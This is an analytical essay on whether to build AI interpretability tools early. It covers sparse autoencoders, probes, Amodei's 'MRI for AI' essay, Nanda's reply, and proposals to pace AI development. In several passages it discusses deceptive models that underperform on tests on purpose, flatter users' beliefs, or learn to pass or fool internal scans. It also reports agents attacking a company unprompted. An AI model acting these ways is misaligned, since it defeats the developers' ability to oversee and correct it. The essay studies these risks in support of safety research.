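# Building interpretability tools before AI systems become dangerous: the lead-time argument

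## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model, as opposed to what the model outputs. Modern AI models are neural networks, very large collections of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network does its task well. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedures that the finished network carries out, and they mostly do not understand them. Interpretability researchers try to work out those procedures, partly out of scientific curiosity and partly for safety. Inspecting a model's internals might reveal that it had learned to mislead its developers, even if it passed every test of its behavior.

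The lead-time argument is about when to do this research. Lead time means the time between starting work on a method and being able to rely on it. If the lead time is long and dangerous systems could arrive soon, researchers who wait for the danger to appear will finish too late. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), gave the argument its best-known form, a call by the head of the AI company Anthropic for an "MRI for AI". Stripped of any particular dates, it has four premises:

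1. A capable model can behave well in front of its examiners without being safe, so examiners have to inspect its internals too.
2. Methods for inspecting internals take years to mature.
3. If researchers put the work off, dangerous systems may arrive before the methods do.
4. What researchers learn on today's models will carry over to the dangerous ones.

Therefore researchers should start now.

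The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the methods matured quickly, a late crash programme would be enough. An early start would produce tools that don't work on the dangerous systems if nothing carried over from earlier ones. Carry-over is also the hardest premise to check. Researchers can look back at how long past methods took to mature, and they can at least forecast when dangerous systems will arrive, but nobody can test a tool on a system that does not exist yet.

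### What researchers look at inside a model

A language model splits text into short pieces, represents each piece as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the ones it receives. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay the same after training. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record every activation exactly, so the difficulty is working out what the numbers mean.

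Researchers have found that many "neurons", the individual positions in the list, respond to several unrelated things. The usual working assumption now is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many of the numbers at once, rather than to a single neuron. Such a pattern is called a feature. The term has no satisfying formal definition yet, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025).

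According to the superposition hypothesis, features get mixed together because networks represent more features than they have dimensions. For example, a plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network could still store three concepts there by pointing three arrows 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). One checks for a concept by multiplying the activations by its arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. If only the first concept is present, it scores 1 and the others score −0.5, which clearly identifies it. If two concepts are present, each scores 0.5, which is weaker but still detectable. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activations are zero, so the scheme works only when few concepts are active at a time. The scheme also explains why a single neuron can respond to several concepts, since the first coordinate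 in the example responds to all three. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features, are an attempt to undo the mixing.

A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one for lying, researchers collect true and false statements from a model, record the activations *a* for each, and fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·a + b* is positive for the false statements and negative for the true ones. Running the probe on new text takes almost no compute. But a probe can find only a concept that researchers have thought to look for and can label, and, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, it detects a correlation. A probe for lying might respond just as strongly when the model summarises a novel about a con man. They think this is tolerable for some purposes, because a probe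 that responds both when a model recognises deception and when it deceives will at least detect the deceiving.

Researchers use steering vectors to test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour. They take a direction *v* that they believe represents a concept and add a multiple of it to the activations *a* while the model runs, so that *a* becomes *a + αv*. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. If the model's behaviour changes as they predicted, they have some evidence that the direction helps produce the behaviour, which a probe alone could not provide.

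Probes and steering vectors are white-box methods, which use a model's internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. They include test questions, staged scenarios and reading the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The chain of thought is an output, even though it looks like a view of the model's internals, and the studies that Sharkey and colleagues cite found it not entirely faithful to the process that produces the answer.

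### Why behaviour may mislead, and why the methods may be slow

The premise about behaviour requires only that black-box tests can fail in the case that matters most, even if they are otherwise useful. Sharkey and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model may deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities, or shape its answers to fit what the user already believes. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, especially where training rewards a model for appearing to have the property that an evaluation tests for.

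A model that can fake its outward behaviour may also be able to fake its internals. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is an early statement of the case for looking inside models. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) It sets out the thinking of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at the AI company OpenAI and who called the post "a pretty accurate description" in the comments. The benefit Olah ranked first was auditing. Before releasing a model, developers would use every available tool to see what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous they would discard the model and train another. Hubinger adds the condition that the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. White-box methods, which examine a model's internals, are therefore less certain to help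 when a model is deceptive, which is also when its outward behaviour is least trustworthy. The premise that two partly independent sources of evidence are better than one still holds, but it does not establish that looking inside a model will show whether it is dangerous.

How long the methods take to develop depends on how much of the research must happen in sequence. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), called this serial depth and compared it to building a skyscraper, where each storey must be in place before the next can begin. (Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.) Deep, novel research might involve a long sequence of such stages, and adding people at the end would then bring diminishing returns. But Ord was least certain about this factor. The examples he knew from business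 lasted a couple of years at most, and he could not say how many years ahead the work needed to begin.

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares illustrated the idea with what he called a toy model. Suppose that aligning an AGI, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend, takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of these divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. The lead time is then 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time to finish the sequential work, even if all 900 of the parallel person-years are gained in exchange. Soares was arguing against researchers who speed up AI in return for some extra safety work, not specifically against people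 who postpone interpretability, but the same arithmetic applies to them if interpretability has a long sequential part.

Soares's support for the lead-time argument is awkward on that point, because one of his clearest examples of work that does not need to happen in sequence was a large number of people studying an AI's mind with transparency tools. He called only theory and the search for the right concepts sequential. A commenter on his note answered that parts of interpretability do have to come in order, such as finding out how to interpret transformers (the network design behind current language models) at all. Another said that engineering can be split well among people working in parallel, citing the pace of technology in wartime. The reply was that a field which does not yet know how to do something even in principle has not reached the engineering stage.

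The record so far suggests that both sides are right, but about different methods. Researchers studied single neurons, found them hard to interpret, proposed superposition as the reason, and then built tools to separate the features mixed together in them. Each step responded to a failure of the one before, and it is hard to see how more researchers could have skipped any of them. Sharkey and colleagues add that, after considerable effort on those tools, the field still needs clearer concepts than superposition provides. Training a probe for one more property, however, mostly takes data and labour. So the lead time is probably long for ambitious interpretability, which tries to understand a network's mechanisms completely or almost completely, but it may be quite short for a probe.

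### Whether the lessons carry over

Olah had a view of how far understanding of weaker models would carry over to stronger ones, which Hubinger reproduces as a curve. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder because, on Olah's theory, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes instead. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper. Olah found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, for example. He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human performance, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people. If the curve is right, early work gains value as models approach human performance and loses it beyond that level, which is about where the most serious dangers might begin.

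Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later in the same comment thread, found the evidence for the curve thin. He wrote that image classifiers seemed to have concepts close to human ones, but that nobody could be confident of this without knowing how the networks construct them. He also distinguished how easily people can understand a concept from how easily they can extract it from a network, which the curve treats as the same thing. People easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists still struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring of a brain. A model could likewise have familiar concepts in a form that no available tool can extract.

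Sharkey and colleagues warn that studying small toy models, or selected subtasks of larger ones, can encourage methods that fail in realistic settings where safety is at stake. They use the term "streetlight interpretability" for choosing tasks because they are easy to define and analyse, which makes the general problem look easier to solve than it is.

The main objection to the lead-time argument is that tools researchers build early, on models that do not yet show the danger, may be tools for the wrong phenomena. The processes inside a future model that deceives its developers may have little in common with those inside a present model that follows an instruction to lie. If so, the early work produces tools that measure something else, and the same effort would have achieved more later, when researchers had a deceptive model to study.

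### The timing condition

If dangerous systems arrive on date *A* and a method has a lead time of *L*, the method will be ready in time only if work on it starts by *A − L*. To use invented figures, if dangerous systems were to arrive in 2034 and a method needed eight years, work would have to begin by 2026.

Neither quantity is known. In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence cannot establish when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for that uncertainty. The latest safe starting date therefore has a range of possible values, and the chance of being ready is the probability that work begins by that date. A delay lowers this chance by the probability that the date falls within the delay. Two people can therefore agree on the average arrival date but disagree about whether to wait, because one of them thinks arrival in the next few years is much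 more likely than the other does.

The condition also treats *A* as fixed, which may be wrong. If understanding networks helps people build better ones, an early start on interpretability brings the danger closer. Hubinger reports that Olah accepted that this would probably happen and was willing to bet that the benefits outweighed it. Olah argued in the comments that designing models from an understanding of how they work was so far behind the usual trial and error that interpretability would help safety well before it helped capabilities.

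### Adding fit

Being ready is worth little if the tool does not suit the danger. Call this fit: how well a tool built earlier suits the dangerous behaviour that later appears. A rough measure of the value of starting at a given time is then

value = P(ready in time) × P(tool fits),

where the second term is the chance that the tool fits, given that it is ready. Waiting lowers the first term and, because researchers get to see more advanced systems, raises the second.

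The figures below are illustrative and estimate nothing.

| | P(ready in time) | P(tool fits) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Wait two years | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Starting now is the better choice here even though the early tool is only half as likely to fit. Waiting would be better only if the chance that the early tool fits fell below 0.16 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.27, with the other figures unchanged. In general, if starting early triples the chance of being ready, it is better than waiting as long as the chance of fit stays above a third of what it would be with a later start.

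Ord argued in 2014 that the discount on early work could be much larger. He wrote that people are "nearsighted with respect to time", because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to act on it. Someone who spent a decade on making self-improving AI safer might find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. At a tenth of the value, an early start would have to make readiness ten times as likely to break even.

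Ord's figure of a tenth reflects more than fit, however, because it also accounts for work that others would have done and work that later tools make easier. It assumes, based on a survey of experts, that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the dangerous systems are only a few years off, a researcher starting today can already study something like their predecessors, and nearsightedness should matter less.

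How far off the danger is also affects the readiness column. The drop from 0.6 to 0.2 in the table implies a 40 per cent chance that the latest safe starting date falls within the next two years, which is a strong assumption. If the 0.6 is instead spread evenly over the next twelve years, a two-year wait lowers readiness by only 0.1, and waiting scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 against 0.24 for starting now. But anyone who thinks the danger is that remote should not expect two years to double the fit. If fit rose only from 0.4 to 0.45, waiting would score about 0.23 and the two options would be nearly level. The better option therefore depends on how fast fit improves compared with how fast the time runs out, and the argument's supporters and critics tend to make different assumptions about both.

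The formula treats readiness as all or nothing, but a half-finished method may still be useful. Sharkey and colleagues think that white-box evaluations are likely feasible already, even with shallow methods that detect only correlations. Rob Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggested that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help, so long as other techniques fill the gaps. The formula also gives a score of zero to a tool that does not fit, although a tool that wrongly reassures the people who rely on it is worse than having none.

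It also leaves out what remains useful when a tool fails. Trained researchers and working software keep much of their value whatever form the danger takes, and Ord held that such general-purpose resources are little affected by nearsightedness. He allowed for some early specialist research on similar grounds, because it can show which parts of a risk deserve attention and can give a subject the academic standing that attracts more people. Olah's plans included much of this. Hubinger recounts that Olah founded a journal, *Distill*, so that researchers could build careers on interpretability, and that he hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists.

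Finally, a field with more than a handful of people can both start now and wait, though the table presents these as a choice. Suppose one group starts now and another in two years, with the chances given in the table, and that the two tools' chances of fitting are independent. In the 20 per cent of cases where the late tool is ready, the early one is also ready, and the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88. In another 40 per cent, only the early tool is ready, and it has a 0.4 chance of fitting. The total chance of having a tool that is ready and fits is 0.176 + 0.16, or about 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the early group alone. The second group requires additional effort but adds roughly 0.10, and would add more if it learned where to look from the first group's mistakes.

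## Anthropic's 2025 call for an "MRI for AI" by 2027

Amodei's essay, published on 24 April 2025, starts from the view that nobody can stop progress in AI but that people can still influence the order in which things arrive. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was that interpretability should reliably detect most of a model's problems. Amodei expected the full "MRI for AI" only several years later. The two targets are easy to confuse. Gülen (2025) reported the 2027 goal under the headline *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, which suits the later target better.

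### What the scan would look for

In Amodei's comparison with medicine, developers would scan a model, train it further to correct the problems they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses one MRI to diagnose a disease and another to see whether the treatment is working. He wanted the scan to be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. It would also show what the model is good and bad at and where it is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. He thought such scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models.

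In a footnote, he addressed a weakness in this routine. If developers train a model until its scan comes back clean, the model may only have learned to pass the scan. He therefore advised against training directly on interpretability results. He also advised against consulting them too often during a training run, because each consultation leaks a little information about the test into the training. Suppose, for illustration, that a scan misses a deceptive model 10 per cent of the time and that every version the developers train is deceptive. If they discard each version that fails and train another, up to ten versions in all, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, provided that the misses are independent. Olah's 2019 plan, in which developers discard a dangerous model and train another, has the same problem.

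Amodei trusted behavioral tests least for detecting deception. Anthropic does look for deception by interacting with its models, but he compared this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answers may be informative, but they are obviously unreliable because a deceptive model would distort them.

He conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by models in real use. Experiments had produced lying models, but only when researchers guided the training in a somewhat artificial way. He saw this as another reason to look inside models, because until someone could observe a model thinking deceitfully, the debate would rest on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable.

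The same lack of evidence is also a problem for his programme. A team that set out in 2025 to build a detector for natural deception had no known example to test it on, which is the clearest case of the problem of fit. Developers could find new jailbreaks only by trial and error, but many already existed, so researchers could immediately test any tool for revealing a model's dangerous knowledge. Another of his examples, lenders who cannot use opaque models for mortgage decisions because the law requires an explanation, also concerned existing systems. The worry about fit therefore applies mainly to deception and power-seeking, the parts of the scan that matter most to the lead-time argument.

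### Why he thought it was within reach

Amodei dated the early period of this research to 2014–2020, when researchers studied image-recognition models. They found single neurons that responded to cars or wheels, and worked out how some of them were connected. For example, a car neuron responded to wheels in the lower part of the object. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic turned to language models. Superposition slowed their work until they and others began using sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's researchers used these to extract over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model.

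The newest results in April 2025 concerned circuits, which are groups of features that carry out a piece of reasoning. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. Researchers had also used circuits to see a model plan its rhymes ahead of time when writing a poem. These results, and an experiment in which several teams found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, had convinced Amodei that the field was close to a breakthrough.

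His optimism rested on how fast the field was moving, because it had so far identified only a small part of what models contain. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million found would be at most about 3 per cent of the total. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. He also granted that a complete catalogue would not by itself make anyone safer, because people would still have to work out how to use it. A year of fast progress is some evidence about the following year, but it is weaker evidence about the last and hardest part of a problem, particularly in a field that had already once had to stop and look for a new method.

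His dates imply a lead time of 16 to 21 years, from the start of the work in 2014 to an MRI that he was willing to bet would be ready between 2030 and 2035. This supports the premise that such methods mature slowly. It also means that the early start had already been made by 2025, and the open question was how much more effort to add.

Amodei believed that more researchers would shorten the wait, since the circuits results had "opened up many directions in parallel", and he called it an ideal time to join the field. He asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He also invited academics, especially neuroscientists, saying that much of the research needs little computing power. By his own account, though, earlier progress was more sequential, since work on features and circuits had to wait until researchers got past superposition. More people will help if no similar obstacle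 lies ahead, which nobody could know in 2025.

### The arithmetic of the two targets

Amodei said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems "in even very advanced AI". He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these dates, the full MRI would arrive three to nine years too late.

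Anthropic's goal for 2027 is better timed, since it falls in the same year as the later of Amodei's two dates for powerful AI and about a year after the earlier one. Amodei did not explain how the goal, to reliably detect most problems, differs from the MRI of 2030 or later. The wording suggests a tool that misses more problems and that researchers have tested on weaker models.

His "as soon as" gives the earliest plausible date for powerful AI, and his "within" gives a latest date for the MRI, so the gap could be smaller than three years, or there could be none. But he was worried about the early dates, and he had no plan that would deliver the full MRI in time for them.

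He proposed gaining time through export controls, which restrict sales of advanced computer chips to China. He expected well-enforced controls to give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years. They could then use part of that lead to hold back the most powerful systems until interpretability was better developed, and still stay ahead. Without the controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, and neither would dare to slow down.

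Even if the leaders used all of a one- or two-year lead, it would only shorten a delay of three to nine years to between one and eight, so a gap would remain. Amodei claimed that such a lead could decide whether the MRI essentially works when it is needed, but this is true only for certain dates. If the MRI is ready in 2030, for example, a two-year lead makes the difference if powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2028 or 2029. The lead is too short if powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2027, and unnecessary if it would arrive in 2030 or later. The lead would help more with the 2027 goal, where the delay is at most about a year.

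The plan also requires the leading companies to agree to wait. In a footnote, Amodei was "quite skeptical" that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. Even with a national lead over China, American companies would still compete with each other. He thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. The field would therefore have to produce some of its most important results early to get the time it needed to mature.

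### Whether a partial tool is enough

Amodei's answer to the gap in years was that partial progress still helps. Every advance lets researchers see more of what happens inside a model and diagnose more of its problems, so each one improves the odds even if the full MRI comes too late. This is a fair reply, and it makes the gap less decisive. How much partial progress helps depends on which problems the tool finds. A tool that detects nine out of ten kinds of problem meets the goal of detecting most of them, but if the kind it misses is deliberate deception, it fails at the main task it was built for.

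Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, replied to Amodei's essay in May 2025. He argued against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, which he had once believed himself. After rereading the essay, he added a correction and apologized, because Amodei had not explicitly made that claim. The rest of his argument, which he left unchanged, applied to a weaker claim that he did attribute to Amodei, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful systems.

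Nanda accepted that a sophisticated model could tell its examiners whatever they wanted to hear. But he objected that people who reject black-box tests for this reason do not hold interpretability to the same standard. Superposition and the errors built into the best available tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that is not trying to hide anything. He concluded that neither approach offers high reliability against superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without a substantial breakthrough. He tentatively suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

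This standard is severe, because two independent checks could meet it together only if each missed no more than about 3 per cent of cases (0.03 × 0.03 is roughly 0.001). If both checks tended to miss the same models, each would need an even lower miss rate.

Nanda wanted to keep interpretability as one safeguard among several, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. He thought people underrated some black-box techniques. For example, an examiner can put the same question to many copies of a model that cannot coordinate and look for inconsistent answers, or edit the model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. He guessed that monitoring the chain of thought would be a better first choice than interpretability for the earliest systems capable of transforming society, which he expected to be much easier to control than a superintelligence.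 He was not very confident about the long run, and said he could not predict what thousands of AI systems doing interpretability research might discover.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the exchange suggests. Detecting most problems requires far less than 99.9 per cent reliability, and Amodei's dates concern a "country of geniuses", which may be nearer to the early systems that Nanda thought manageable. Amodei also said he did not regard interpretability as the only tool for reducing risk. Nanda's argument does weaken the idea of an MRI that developers could rely on by itself once it was finished. If he is right, the tool will never be ready for that use, and another year of research is worth whatever it adds to the other safeguards.

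### From export controls to pacing

The timing would improve if interpretability matured faster or powerful AI arrived later. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues for speeding up interpretability. It contrasts an estimate of 5 to 10 years for reliable interpretability with forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027, and warns that the government may have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind. It attributes the 5 to 10 years to "AI companies" but cites only Amodei's essay for the figure, so the two documents should not count as independent estimates.

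The memo has three recommendations. The government should make interpretability a strategic priority in its national AI research plan and fund it through grants, prizes and tax credits. It should also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, under which they would attack AI systems meant for high-stakes uses and then try to repair the weaknesses they found. Finally, agencies that buy AI should prefer systems that are easier to interpret.

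The national plan sets priorities for three to five years, so funding from a 2025 plan would support work until 2028 or 2030. It might make the MRI arrive sooner, but it could hardly have done much to deliver it by 2027. Giving preference to interpretable systems would require some way of ranking them, which the Federation of American Scientists acknowledged was difficult at the time. Amodei had made a similar point in arguing against requiring companies to scan their models. He wrote that the practice was so undeveloped that it was not clear what a law should require, and he preferred a rule that companies disclose how they use interpretability before a release.

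By 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on delay. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) judged the world to be considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. In a passage Lockwood quotes on his website, Amodei wrote that one generation of AI might be building the next by itself within one or two years. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI was now speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Neither was the kind of evidence he had expected in 2025. People could observe the attack from the outside, without seeing the models' internals.

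The September proposal has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and Anthropic committed to do this on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step addresses the problem of domestic rivals, which he had left unsolved in 2025. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he still supported chip controls.

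Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and thought using it to advance alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express listed four uses the essay gave for the time: running the companies' operations better, alignment, interpretability, and more time for testing, whereas the whole 2025 essay had been about interpretability.

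Amodei wrote that he had not wanted a slowdown when people proposed a pause in 2023, because the models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, he wrote, whereas current models were an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. This is close to the critics' view that early work is likely to study the wrong thing. It does not quite contradict the lead-time argument, because he was discussing whether to delay AI, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers had been working on those weaker models since 2021. Research on weak models can still produce better tools, but his explanation suggests that the early years were more useful for building those tools than for learning about misbehaviour.

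Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* records that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, Donald Trump rejected it, and China's *Global Times* accused it of aiming to hold back Chinese AI. Others doubted that Anthropic was following its own advice. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reviews complaints by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, including that the company was spending heavily on automating AI research and had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei responded with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including its support for export controls. If both lists are accurate, Anthropic was working to gain time through policy while losing some of that time through its own research.

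At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include measures to pace the frontier and speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He still considered a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has separately promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or to explain why it decided against one.

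Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a year or two is not enough. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concluded that such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

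The dates give Lifland some support, at least on interpretability. In a May 2026 note, Anthropic described the next one or two years as the period "when powerful AI may be developed", which suggests 2027 or 2028. The table combines this with Amodei's 2025 estimate for the MRI, which it leaves unchanged.

| Date of the estimate for powerful AI | Powerful AI | Full MRI | Years late | Years late after gaining one or two years |
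|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2026–2027 | 2030–2035 | 3–9 | 1–8 |
| May 2026 | 2027–2028 | 2030–2035 | 2–8 | 0–7 |

Powerful AI was now expected about a year later, which helps a little. A slowdown of one or two years now closes the gap only if everything goes well: powerful AI would have to arrive in 2028 without the slowdown, the slowdown would have to gain two full years, and the MRI would have to be ready in 2030. The table would be too pessimistic if AI systems have greatly accelerated interpretability research since 2025. Lifland said he had accounted for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI and still expected the work to take longer.

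### Where the 2027 goal stands

No public measure of the 2027 goal appears to exist. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals with a log of every change. On 19 October 2026 it contained five goals, covering computer security, investigating misuse, monitoring the company's own AI development, and two policy proposals. None concerns interpretability, and the 2027 target does not appear in the log.

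The closest match to the 2027 goal was an alignment target that Anthropic set in February 2026, with a deadline of 1 October. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed and withdrawn targets, the company planned to assess its models' alignment with both interpretability and other methods, and wanted interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This is much more modest than reliably detecting most problems, since a method could add useful information and still miss most of them. Even so, Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability part, compared with high confidence in the rest.

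It also warned that applying interpretability techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time until the model's initial release. The results would then come too late to inform the decision to release it. This delay can recur with each new model, in addition to the years it takes to develop a method.

Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026, while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment. In its closing note, it said that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include interpretability evidence. It had also tested its methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave, though less extensively than it had intended. These are signs of real use, which was far less common in April 2025. But Anthropic did not say in the note whether interpretability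 had revealed anything that behavioural tests missed, which was the purpose of the goal.

The same roadmap includes another goal that is measurable, an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic compared the two on eight questions and three generations of safety filter, and the automated system did at least as well as the best human entry in all 24 combinations. A comparable test of the 2027 goal would need a set of problems, and would measure the share that interpretability detects and the rate of false alarms. Assembling the set is the hard part, because nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with a real model, and without one "most" has no definite meaning. Researchers can plant the flaws themselves, but then they have to assume that planted flaws resemble natural ones.

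Anthropic can still meet the goal in 2027, although its interpretability researchers shifted towards nearer-term work in December 2026. It has little time by its own forecast of AI capabilities. Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or at least greatly speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers, including those who develop AI. It expects to be running systematic alignment audits consistently by then, but the roadmap gives no figure for the share of problems that interpretability should catch in them.

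## Sparse autoencoders, from toy models to safety tests

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) revived progress in language-model interpretability after superposition had slowed it, and much of Amodei's optimism in 2025 was based on results from SAEs. Their short, well-documented history makes them a good case for measuring lead time. Researchers eventually compared them with a much simpler tool on a safety task, and the simpler tool performed better.

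### How the method works

An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train separately from the model they want to study. They run the model on a large amount of text, record its activations at one layer, and train the SAE on the recordings. For each list of activations *x*, the procedure has three steps:

1. Encode. The SAE computes a strength for each of a large number of candidate features, usually far more than there are numbers in *x*. The strength of feature *i* is *fᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ·x + bᵢ*), where ReLU replaces any negative result with zero.
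2. Reconstruct. Each feature has a direction *dᵢ*. The SAE multiplies every direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant *b*, to get an imitation of the original activations, *x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*.
3. Penalise. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss, which rises with a poor imitation and with the use of many features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following loss, averaged over all the recordings:

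L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them. The second is the sum of the active features' strengths, weighted by the constant λ. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should learn. They work out what a feature means after training, mainly by reading the passages of text that activate it most.

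Reconstruction error measures how much of the activations the features leave out. It doesn't show whether the missing part was important, or whether the features match the concepts the model uses. The earlier example of three concepts stored in a plane shows how a mismatch can arise. When the first two concepts are both present, the activations are (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). An SAE with one feature per concept can reproduce this exactly, at a penalty of 2λ. But (0.5, 0.87) also has length 1, so a single feature pointing in that direction reproduces it equally well at a penalty of λ. If the two concepts often occur together, training will favour a feature for the pair, even though the network stores them separately.

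The penalty also lowers the strengths. If only the first concept is present and the SAE gives it a strength of *f*, the loss is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the SAE gives a strength of 0.9 to a concept whose true strength is 1. Templeton and colleagues believed that this effect, known as shrinkage, significantly harmed their SAEs.

### Twenty months from toy model to commercial model

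The timeline can start on 14 September 2022, when *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on invented data. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it stored additional ones, with some interference between them. The researchers thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

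An earlier starting date is also defensible. Dictionary learning, the general technique behind SAEs, comes from 1990s research on biological neurons. Templeton and colleagues note that another group applied a version of it to transformers in 2021. But *Toy Models of Superposition* gave interpretability researchers a specific reason to want it.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes what Anthropic's team tried in the following year before turning to SAEs. One plan was to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time. The team expected these models to perform worse but be easy to interpret. After significant work, they found that individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

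They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two concepts, even without superposition. The team also tried standard dictionary learning, which overfitted, and settled on SAEs, a simpler approximation that could handle very large datasets.

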